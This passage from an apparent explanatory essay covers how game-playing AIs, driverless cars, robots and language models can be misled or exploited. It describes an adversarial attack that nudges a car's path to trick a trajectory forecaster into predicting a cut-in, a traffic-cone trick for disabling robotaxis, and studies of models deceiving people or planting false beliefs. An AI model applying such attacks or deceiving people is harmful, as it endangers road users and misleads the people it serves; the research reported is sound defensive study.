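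Ataraxos uses a separate belief network to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on games between copies of the finished policy, in which they knew every piece's identity. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Ataraxos's input for each piece includes whether that piece has ever fled from a threat or passed up a chance to attack. An opponent can fake these cues, but the network learned from games in which both sides had reason to fake them, so it should discount them to some extent.

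To choose a move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample possible identities for the hidden pieces. It tries each candidate move on those samples, with the move network playing both sides for about 40 more moves, and estimates who is winning at the end. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. In its most important match, it ran 1,000 of these trials per move, in about 1.26 seconds.

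The search has to stay close to the original policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for straying from it, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, far below the 2095 it achieved with no search at all. They explain that the search had adapted to quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share. Replacing the learned guesses about hidden pieces with ones that assumed random play lowered the rating by only about 70 points, enough to turn an even match into roughly 60–40, and the margins of error overlap. Inferring the opponent's hidden pieces seems to have helped Ataraxos a little, while relying too heavily on a model of the opponent hurt it badly.

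### Three weeks to find a weakness

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world championships and more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. He had three weeks, with time to prepare between games, and received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

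Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur in fewer than three series in 10,000. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer was learning as he went, but that should have helped him. The following month, visitors to the world championship played 40 games against the program and won two.

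Niemeijer had even more practice at Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos without search and lost 26 to 21, with three draws. He then played 50 more against the full program, which used the same opening arrangements and had a similar style. He lost those 31 to 14, with five draws, so search helped the program more than anything he had learned helped him.

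An opponent's freedom to look for weaknesses matters a great deal, as an earlier program shows. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a machine, let alone one with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including Niemeijer, beat it. This account comes from a rival team, whose own program never played DeepNash because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

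Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to read. It avoids some bluffs that people often use and tries others that they consider far too risky. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's creators, says that a person may become alarmed when his most valuable piece is exposed, whereas the program doesn't overreact or give away its secrets. None of this requires it to understand bluffing as people do. Guinness's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* reports that DeepNash's developers suggested the word "bluffing" might refer to a mental state their program couldn't have.

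### Feints in the fog

In the online game Generals.io, each player builds an army and tries to capture the enemy's base, called a general. Players see only their own territory, the squares next to it, and a scoreboard showing each side's total army and land. A player can feint towards one flank to draw the defenders away, then send the real attack round through squares the enemy can't see.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play this game in seven days on four graphics processors. It trained only against the current version of itself and was rewarded for winning, with a bonus for varying its choices. During two months on the public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

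It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest program for Generals.io that doesn't learn. On each turn, Human.exe checks about 30 hand-written plans in a fixed order and carries out the first that applies. To allow for hidden attacks, Human.exe tracks armies that disappear into the fog and the routes they may have taken. The 13 wins imply, with 95% confidence, that the trained program would win at least 79% of games against Human.exe. They don't show why it won, since it may have outplayed Human.exe at everything, with or without feints.

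The trained program also keeps track of what it can't see. Straka and colleagues found a part of its network whose activity seems to follow the likely position of the enemy's general. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, that activity peaked within one small block of the general's true position on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guesses.

This program still lost about 30% of its games against humans rated 100 or more, and 26% of its 256 games against one player. That player had plenty of opportunity to look for a weakness, but the losses don't show that there was one, because neither side can see the whole map and even an unexploitable player would sometimes lose. The match records also don't separate games decided by a feint from the rest, so they are indirect evidence of how well the program copes with feints.

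### What a match can't measure

The attacks on KataGo showed that a program can beat champions and still be highly exploitable. Niemeijer had much less chance to find a weakness in twenty games than an attacker has in millions of games against a frozen copy of the program.

In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several leading no-limit poker programs with a fairly simple attack. The programs had been built to approximate an equilibrium and had done well in competitions, but they lost more than three big blinds a hand, while a player who folded every hand would have lost 0.75.

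There seems to be no published attempt to train an attacker against Ataraxos or the Generals.io program, although both teams have released code that should make one easier. Researchers have tested similar methods on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Straka and colleagues cite a large comparison by Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in which carefully tuned general-purpose methods with simple regularisation matched or beat algorithms based on game theory. According to MIT News, specialists had long assumed that the game-theory algorithms would clearly win at games with hidden information. This result makes it more likely that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, but a method can work well in a small game and still leave exploitable weaknesses in one as large as Stratego. Programs for hidden-information games may have one advantage over KataGo, because they need to vary their play,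 which should expose them to a wider range of positions in training.

Even a perfect equilibrium strategy guarantees its result only in a contest between two players with exactly opposed interests. With three players, two can gang up on the third. Pluribus, the successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but no theorem guaranteed that it would. When interests overlap, as in a negotiation where both sides want a deal, an equilibrium strategy may do badly against someone who doesn't play the matching strategy, and both sides can lose.

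The machine also has to know the rules. In the one-bet game, calling half the time is right only if the bettor has enough losing hands to bluff with. If nine hands in ten were winners, a player who called half the time would concede 1.35 a hand, while one who always folded would concede only 1. Outside games, opponents can also make moves that nobody listed. For example, an equilibrium between sentries and Marines who walk or crawl would not cover a Marine in a cardboard box.

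The methods behind Ataraxos depend on large amounts of simulated practice. A computer can play 163 million games of Stratego in a week, but real events such as burglaries can't be staged that many times for training. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect practical uses where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

### The temptation to exploit a weak player

An equilibrium strategy often fails to take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Against a bettor who bluffs with every losing hand, a caller who tosses a coin to decide whether to call concedes 0.75 a hand, while one who always calls concedes only 0.50. A machine that kept a record of past hands could detect the excessive bluffing and start calling every bet.

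But the bettor can then mislead it. As long as the machine calls half the time, bluffing with every losing hand costs him nothing. Once his record has led it to call every bet, he can stop bluffing and collect 1 a hand. The early bluffs are a feint, which works only because the machine learns from them.

In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called restricted Nash response. The program assumes that its opponent will follow his observed habits with probability p and otherwise play whatever hurts the program most, and it finds the best strategy against that mixture. When p is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, the program exploits the habits as much as it can.

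In the one-bet game, calling every bet instead of half of them saves 0.25 a hand if the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, and costs 0.25 if he has stopped bluffing. The machine should therefore call every bet if p is more than ½, and otherwise keep tossing its coin. Full poker offers many strategies between these two. Johanson and colleagues found that a program could become much less exploitable by giving up a small part of its profit from a weak opponent.

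Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2012 that a program can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking its guarantee. It has to wait for a "gift", a mistake that would cost the opponent money even against an equilibrium strategy, and can then risk no more than it has gained on average from gifts. For example, a bettor who checks a winning hand earns 1 instead of an average of 1.5, so he gives away 0.5. Calling every bet can cost the machine at most 0.25 a hand more than tossing a coin, so it can afford to call every bet for two hands.

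A caller who decides by tossing a coin gains nothing when the bettor bluffs too often, so excessive bluffing isn't a gift in this game. A safe machine could not punish it until the bettor made some other mistake. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods on Kuhn poker, a simple game with three cards. Against strong opponents who adapted, all the safe methods did better than a program that chose the best response to the play it had seen.

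*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) learns to exploit weak players without this kind of accounting. It extends an existing poker program with a network that reads the record of every earlier hand in the session. It trained against hand-written weak players, strong versions of itself and a collection of its older versions. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for a program trained in the older way. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. In Leduc, it also had a clear advantage against weak players it hadn't met in training.

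Murgoci and colleagues report that this didn't make it do worse against equilibrium opponents. That is weak evidence of safety, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit mistakes. In the one-bet game, that opponent would do equally well against every calling frequency in the table. The weak players also never changed their habits, so its winnings against them don't show what would happen against someone who faked a weakness and then dropped it. Practice against its older versions, which could also read the session's history, may have given it some protection.

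### Patrols that attackers can't predict

A guard who can cover only one of two doors can also use an equilibrium strategy. Suppose a thief would gain 3 by getting through door A unguarded, 1 through door B, and nothing through a guarded door. If the guard always covers A, the thief takes 1 from B. If the guard covers each door half the time, the thief goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. The equilibrium strategy is to cover A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼, so the thief averages 3 × ¼ = 0.75 at A and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 at B. The guard can't reduce the thief's average gain below 0.75 without information about where the thief is going. Unlike a guard who relies on goal recognition, this guard doesn't look at the thief's path, so a feint can't change which door he covers.

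Researchers at the University of Southern California, led by Milind Tambe, applied this reasoning to real patrols. From 2007, their program ARMOR helped police at Los Angeles International Airport decide when to set up checkpoints on the approach roads and where to send dog patrols. The researchers assumed that attackers would watch the patrols before choosing a target. Attackers could learn how often the police covered each place, but not where the police would be on a given day.

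The U.S. Coast Guard began using a related program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011. Earlier records showed a weekly pattern in the patrols that an observer could have learned, and the new schedules removed it. A team assigned to think like attackers also judged the port better protected than before. Expert judgement is a limited test, but attacks on ports are too rare for counting them to reveal much.

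Fare dodging is common enough that inspection schedules can be compared by how many people they catch. In a trial on the Los Angeles rail network, Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues compared schedules based on game theory with schedules that chose every option with equal probability. Inspectors caught more people without valid tickets when they used the game-theoretic schedules. Both kinds of schedule were unpredictable, so the advantage probably came from sending inspectors more often to the places where they were most useful.

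## Vehicles and robots among people who can exploit them

A self-driving car can't decide at random whether to brake for someone in the road, the way a ticket inspector can skip trains at random to stay unpredictable. It has to predict what the people around it will do and avoid hitting any of them. People can cause it trouble by behaving in ways that make its predictions wrong, or by letting it predict correctly and taking advantage of the fact that it will stop.

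### From camera to brakes

A self-driving system usually handles people in stages. A detector finds them in each camera image or laser scan and draws a box around each one. A tracker links the boxes over time, so that a woman at a bus stop counts as the same woman half a second later. A forecasting model then predicts each person's movement over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Another model may estimate the probability that someone at the kerb is about to cross. Finally, a planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car away from where people are likely to be.

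Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*, describe a model that uses video to estimate the probability that a pedestrian intends to cross the road. For each frame, it takes a square of the image around the pedestrian, which includes some of the kerb or crossing, along with the position of the pedestrian's bounding box, the positions of nearby traffic, lights, signs, crossings and bus stops, and the car's own motion. A network with a memory of earlier frames combines these inputs to estimate the probability and to label what the person is doing, such as waiting or walking towards the crossing. The model also predicts the person's actions over the next five frames and uses that prediction to help estimate their present intent.

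This model learns only what people look like shortly before they cross, unlike goal-recognition programs based on inverse planning. Someone who looks like that but stays on the kerb should therefore fool it.

How likely a collision must be before the car should brake depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, and the car can only stop or carry on. It should then stop whenever the probability of a collision is above about 0.1%. A person's feint can therefore stop the car even if the car estimates only a small chance that they will cross. In practice, the car can also slow down a little while it gathers more evidence, which is less disruptive than stopping.

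### What the crossing data leave out

Yao and colleagues tested their model on PIE and JAAD, two public collections of video filmed from cars. PIE has six hours of driving and 1,842 pedestrians, and JAAD has 346 clips and 686 pedestrians. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) gives JAAD's total as 2,800, probably because that figure includes people without behaviour labels.

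Neither PIE nor JAAD has a label for people who are trying to mislead the car. *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 such datasets, and most of those that cover pedestrians record only whether each person crosses. None of the intention types it lists is a pretence. Someone in PIE or JAAD may have feinted, but nobody could use these labels to measure how well a model copes with feints.

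PIE's creators, Amir Rasouli and colleagues, labelled intent by asking people to watch the clips and judge whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. A convincing feint would have fooled these viewers too, and the model would then have been trained to treat it as a real intention to cross.

In the published data, hesitant pedestrians are the closest match to people who fake a crossing. Bokkasam and colleagues filmed dense traffic in a South Asian city, where people often start to cross, pause, change direction or turn back because drivers rarely give way. They scored eight models with the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.86 on the PIE dataset and 0.82 on JAAD, but only 0.71 on the new videos. Darkness and blocked views also made the new videos harder, so hesitation accounts for only part of the drop.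 Still, models that struggle with real hesitation are unlikely to do better when people fake it.

These are research models. Companies that run driverless taxis train theirs on far larger private collections, and outsiders can't check whether those include feints.

### Misleading a forecast without leaving the lane

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how far someone could deliberately mislead a forecasting model. The attacker drives a car near the self-driving one. The model predicts where the attacker's car will go next from its recent positions, typically over two or three seconds. The attacker follows a slightly altered path, chosen to make that prediction as wrong as possible.

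The altered path had to look like normal driving. It could never be more than 1 metre from the original, so a car in the middle of its lane would stay in it. Its speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration also had to stay within three standard deviations of the average in the recorded traffic. The researchers searched for the worst path within those limits, using the same kind of gradient steps as attacks on image classifiers. A method that only queried the model, without access to its weights, worked about as well.

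The researchers tested the attack on ten combinations of forecasting model and traffic data, with 100 scenes from each dataset. On average, the attack increased the distance between the predicted and actual positions by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the average error in the intended direction was more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane, which they considered enough to change the car's plans. On one dataset, shifting paths by at most 20 centimetres still raised the error by 86%. When the attack had to work continuously for three seconds, only 22% of the errors exceeded half a lane.

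In one example, the attacker's car drove alongside the self-driving car and stayed in its lane, but shifts of up to 50 centimetres made the model predict that it was about to cut in. Under the logic of Baidu's open-source driving software, the self-driving car would brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than the software's limit for normal driving. The researchers reproduced the attack on Baidu's software in a simulator but didn't try it on a road, where an attacker would also have to follow the path very precisely.

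A model's accuracy in ordinary traffic did not reliably predict its accuracy under attack. On two of the three datasets, a simpler model was more accurate under attack than the model that was best on normal paths, apparently because the simpler model relied mainly on the last two positions and ignored changes to earlier ones. Giving a model a map of the road also helped, since an attacker can't alter the map by swerving.

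In the altered paths, the car sped up and slowed down unusually often, so the researchers tried smoothing the recorded paths and adding random disturbances to the training data. Using both cut the error under attack by 26% but raised it by 11% in normal traffic. They also built a detector for paths with very uneven acceleration, which caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of normal paths. If one car in 10,000 were attacking, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms for every attack caught. Screening employees for spies also produces many false alarms for each spy caught, but the ratio here is worse.

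All of this concerns one car attacking another. A pedestrian can stop or turn much more sharply than a car, and so can make a wider range of misleading movements, but few pedestrians could follow a computed path to within centimetres. A pedestrian would be more likely to use an ordinary feint, such as stepping off the kerb and back.

### Who crosses first

Someone who wants a self-driving car to stop can walk in front of it. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2016) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians now usually give way even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them much more than the driver, and because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

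Suppose, as an illustration, that crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit costs 100. If there is a 2% chance that the driver won't yield, stepping out is worth on average

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

so the pedestrian waits. If the car is certain to yield, stepping out is worth 1, so the pedestrian crosses. The choice changes when the chance of not yielding is 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

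The car could predict all of this perfectly and still lose, because braking is its best response to a pedestrian who is about to step out. Better forecasts would let it brake earlier and more gently, but it would have to wait just as long. The equilibrium strategies that protect poker programs don't help either, because this isn't a zero-sum game. Both sides lose if they collide, and the side that puts less weight on avoiding a collision has the advantage.

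The argument assumes that the car has room to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. At 30 km/h it needs about 6 metres. Stepping out is therefore safest on slow city streets, which also have the most pedestrians.

It also assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. If they can't, and human drivers fail to yield 2% of the time, stepping into the road becomes worthwhile only once slightly more than half of all cars are driverless. If they can, they could exploit the first driverless car on the street. Waymo's taxis are easy to recognise by their large roof sensors.

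### What people have done so far

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested how people reacted to a seemingly driverless car in 2015, before driverless taxis were common. They hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat, added fake sensors to the car and drove it around Stanford University. They filmed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle and interviewed 30, of whom 26 believed it was driving itself. Most people crossed normally. Only two clearly avoided walking in front of it, both on the day when the driver approached faster and sometimes moved off again after stopping.

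The researchers don't describe anyone blocking the car on purpose. If nobody did, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, because the sample was only 67 people. Those people were also on a university campus in Silicon Valley and had little time with the car to learn what they could get away with around it.

Some people did harass cars like this one in later experiments. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) reports ten cases across five studies in three countries over four years, all involving a car with a hidden driver. It calls this behavior "griefing", a term from online games for using the rules in unintended ways to upset other players. The cases ranged from playful to aggressive. They show that people in different places do this, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people encountered the cars.

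Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, studied 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots on streets and pavements. Six people stepped in front of a robot to see what it would do. One pretended to tie their shoelaces to hide why they were standing there. This probably made no difference to the robot, which would have to stop for a person in its way whatever they were doing.

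Most of the behaviour was kinder. In 14 cases a robot couldn't continue without help, and in 13 of them passers-by pushed it, cleared its path or pressed the button at a crossing. Nobody interfered with a robot in difficulty. These figures aren't rates for ordinary encounters either, because the researchers found the videos with search terms such as "delivery robot lost", and people tend to post unusual events. Four of the six people who stepped in front of a robot were also filming or knew that someone else was.

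People also misread the robots. At one junction, a robot was waiting for the road to clear and showed no sign of crossing, but three of five drivers stopped to let it go. Other people assumed that a robot had stopped because it had seen them, when it might have stopped for some other reason.

Blocking an occupied taxi is more serious. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was until they left. Nothing suggests that it misread the men, and it was right not to drive at them, but staying put left its passenger unable to get away. A human driver might have reversed away or edged forward until the men moved.

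Activists had already used the same caution against empty cars. In 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel published instructions for disabling driverless taxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The cone signalled that something was wrong, so the car stopped until someone removed the cone.

No operator or regulator seems to publish a rate for deliberate obstruction. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but that requirement doesn't cover someone who blocks a taxi for five minutes and walks away. A video of one incident is little evidence of how common such incidents are. Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025, so even 100 blocked cars a week would have been fewer than one per 2,500 rides. The risk could be much higher than average late at night or on particular streets.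 To measure the rate, operators would have to count deliberate obstruction separately from other stops and publish that count with the number of trips.

### The robot that finds no safe path

Robots can also get stuck when nobody is trying to stop them. In a busy enough crowd, a cautious planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

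Suppose a robot rejects any path with more than a 5% chance of collision, and each person nearby has an independent 2% chance of walking into the path. With two people the total risk is about 4%, so the robot goes, but a third person raises it to nearly 6%, and the robot stays where it is. Looking further ahead makes this worse, because a person could be in many more places in five seconds than in one.

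More accurate forecasts of each person's path don't necessarily solve the problem. If four people walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot that plans as if they won't react to it, even a perfect forecast of where they are heading leaves it no gap, though one of them would probably step aside.

The remedy is to predict the robot's movements and everyone else's together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a probability for each possible path a person might take. They then multiply the probabilities for a whole set of paths, including the robot's, by a weight for each pair of walkers at each moment:

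1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, α sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets how much space they keep. If α is 1, the weight is zero when the two walkers would be in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. Sets of paths that end in a collision therefore become very unlikely, while sets in which the person and the robot each move over a little remain plausible. The robot takes the first step of the most likely set, looks again and recalculates.

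The researchers tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. They completed 488 runs with several methods. At about one person per square metre, their best cooperative method performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

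That is good evidence that expecting cooperation helps in an ordinary crowd, but much weaker evidence that it helps in a hostile one. Signs warned diners about the robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres of it, which probably made people behave better. The method's main assumption is that people will make room. If someone refuses to move, the robot must notice quickly or it will keep heading for a gap that won't open.

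People's cooperation can also become an excuse for making them give way to robots. In one of the videos Yu and colleagues studied, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way past a robot. If designers train robots on how readily people move aside, the robots may learn to rely on this even with people who find it difficult.

The robot in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, works out the zone where it would be likely to freeze, and steers around that zone. This requires less of other people, but the robot needs another route to take.

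### Making cars harder to push around

The most direct response is to make the cars drive more assertively. In 2025 Waymo told reporters that it had done this with its taxis, partly because very passive cars can disrupt traffic. A car can be more assertive without hitting anyone, for example by taking its turn at a junction instead of waiting for everyone else, or by continuing when a person at the kerb seems undecided.

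But when an assertive car doesn't slow down, it deters a nervous pedestrian who has priority more than a man who intends to block it, because he knows it will brake. Raising the pass mark on a test that people can game has a similar effect, and much of the burden falls on honest people. To deter the man in the crosswalk game, the car would actually have to fail to stop for him about 1% of the time, which no regulator should accept.

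*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week that failed to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that the law requires the car to yield whatever the software predicts.

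His count shows that pedestrians can't always rely on Waymos to stop, though the crosswalk game assumes they can. It doesn't show how often the cars fail to yield, or whether they do so more often than human drivers, because the summary leaves out how many Waymos stopped and how human drivers behaved at the same crossing. Waymo reports far fewer injuries to pedestrians per mile than human drivers cause, but its figures don't measure failures to yield, since a car that speeds past someone waiting at the kerb causes no injury.

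A car can also make small movements to find out what someone intends. In simulations published in 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a self-driving car edge towards a human driver's lane and watch the response. An attentive driver would slow down, while a distracted one might not. A car could similarly creep forward at a crossing to see whether a person at the kerb steps back.

Stepping in front of a car that you think might hit you is a costly signal, so it is strong evidence that you want to cross. If you know the car will always stop, standing your ground carries no risk and gives little evidence of whether you are crossing or just being awkward. A car that creeps forward can also confuse people. When the *Ghost Driver* car restarted after stopping, some pedestrians hesitated and looked for a driver.

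Remote staff can help once a car is stuck. They can talk to the passenger, call the police or suggest another route, and they may recognise a prank that the software treats as an ordinary obstacle. They still can't make it safe to drive at a person, and too many requests at once can delay their help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and Waymo said the surge in requests caused delays. A group of people blocking many cars at once might cause similar delays.

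After children in a Japanese shopping mall obstructed, kicked and punched a robot, Dražen Brščić and colleagues programmed it to predict when abuse was likely and move away beforehand. They reported in 2015 that this reduced the abuse. A driverless taxi has less freedom to leave, but it could avoid stopping where people have repeatedly blocked cars.

Cities could also change their streets, and Millard-Ball describes two opposite approaches. Planners could put up fences, remove crossings and fine people who step into the road, which would keep traffic moving by making life worse for people on foot. Or they could give busy centres over to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge, so walking in front of cars would matter much less. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a third possibility he raises, that people keep driving themselves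 because a car that always yields is too slow.

The law has so far moved away from fining pedestrians. Since 2023, California police have been able to stop people for jaywalking only when a collision is an immediate danger, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. Penalties for deliberately trapping a passenger would be easier to justify, and the cars' cameras could supply the evidence. Such penalties would probably deter a prankster more than someone who is drunk or violent.

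Fowler complained in 2024 that a driverless car couldn't get a meaningful traffic ticket in California. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, for example by failing to yield at a crossing. A notice isn't a fine, but it gives the regulator a record of cars that don't stop when they should. There is still no equivalent public record of cars that people have stopped on purpose.

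## Whether language models are harder to deceive

A driverless taxi can't tell a prankster from a pedestrian who is slow to cross, because its software has learned how people move and little else about them. A large language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including confessions, spy novels and advice on spotting a dishonest landlord. If narrow systems are easy to fool because they lack general knowledge of people, a language model should be harder to fool.

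ELIZA, the first well-known program people could chat with, had no such knowledge. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, matched the sentence to a pattern and put the remaining words into a template. If someone typed "I am worried about my exam", it could find "I am", change "my" to "your", and print "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If it found no keyword, it returned to an earlier phrase or printed a stock remark such as "Please go on".

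ELIZA would have given the same reply to someone who had lied about the exam. It could hardly be deceived, because it drew no conclusions about the speaker. But anyone who learned its patterns could steer what it printed.

A language model learns by predicting the next word. Keeping track of what a character in a story has and hasn't seen helps it predict what she will do. Training therefore favours anything in the network that does this, whether a general model of people or a large stock of familiar plots.

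### Stories about hidden objects

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what someone else believes and wants. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child hears that a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out, and that his mother moves it to another. The child has to say where the boy will look for it. A child who chooses the first cupboard has distinguished what the boy believes from what is true.

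In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that language models did about as well on theory-of-mind tasks as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the original stories, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

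*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the model may have failed because it was trained only on language and had never seen a transparent bag. That is a weaker explanation for why the model also failed when the woman had filled the bag herself.

Kosinski later had a research assistant, who didn't know his hypothesis, write 40 new tasks that couldn't have been in the models' training data. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly on all eight versions of its story, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

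Newer models do better still. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task in which adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there. GPT-5 put that chance at about 0% and gave nearly 100% to the place that matched the character's belief. The older GPT-4o was much less consistent.

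According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models now match people on static tests like these, but the link between representing a belief and planning an action is brittle. The tests are also old and widely discussed, so models have probably trained on examples of them. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model than in a child.

### Answering and acting

To resist a deceiver, a machine has to work out correctly what someone believes and then act on it. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests part of this with 1,147 short stories. In one, a woman takes a can of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. Leading models of the time did well on the first kind of question and poorly on the other two.

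Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the test to three fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. A score so far below that suggests the model was answering from the facts of the story, in which the crisps are mouldy, rather than from what the woman could see.

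When the researchers added a reminder of the character's mental state, the score rose to 63.2%. So many of the model's errors came from not using information it could supply when asked. This is worrying in a machine that has to deal with liars, because a liar won't provide the reminder. The largest of the three models has 20 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

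In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models, including several leading ones, in a game where they had to act. The model reads about characters, including itself, who enter and leave a room while objects move between containers. One character then has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer scores a point for that character's team. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell a character something or ask a question, or it can do nothing and lose nothing. For instance, it should correct a teammate whose information is out of date, but not an opponent.

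When models had to choose without writing out any reasoning, all those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones tracked other characters' knowledge about as well as ten human volunteers did, but no model could reliably recognise that its own information might be out of date unless it reasoned in writing first. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks.

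A deceiver could exploit two of the errors. Models that didn't write out their reasoning tended to share information indiscriminately, even with an opponent. They also failed to notice what they might have missed, and a deceiver usually depends on the target missing something. Ten volunteers are too few to compare the models with people precisely, and Ackerman doesn't try to.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs in others. Six models had to move characters and objects around a building so that particular characters ended up with particular beliefs, some of them false. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, though its results varied more with the setting than theirs did. People and models were both worse at creating false beliefs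 than true ones.

Skill at deceiving others doesn't show skill at detecting deception. The deceiver knows the truth and chooses what to hide, while the target has to discover that something is missing. The UK AI Security Institute's incident report of August 2026 is therefore evidence that models can deceive people, but not that they notice when people deceive them.

### Lies in games and negotiations

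In the party games Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In 2024, Byunghwa Yoo and Kyung-Joong Kim had language models read games between people and pick out the deceivers. The models were more accurate than the human players had been. This is encouraging, though people do poorly at this task, as they do in laboratory studies of lie detection.

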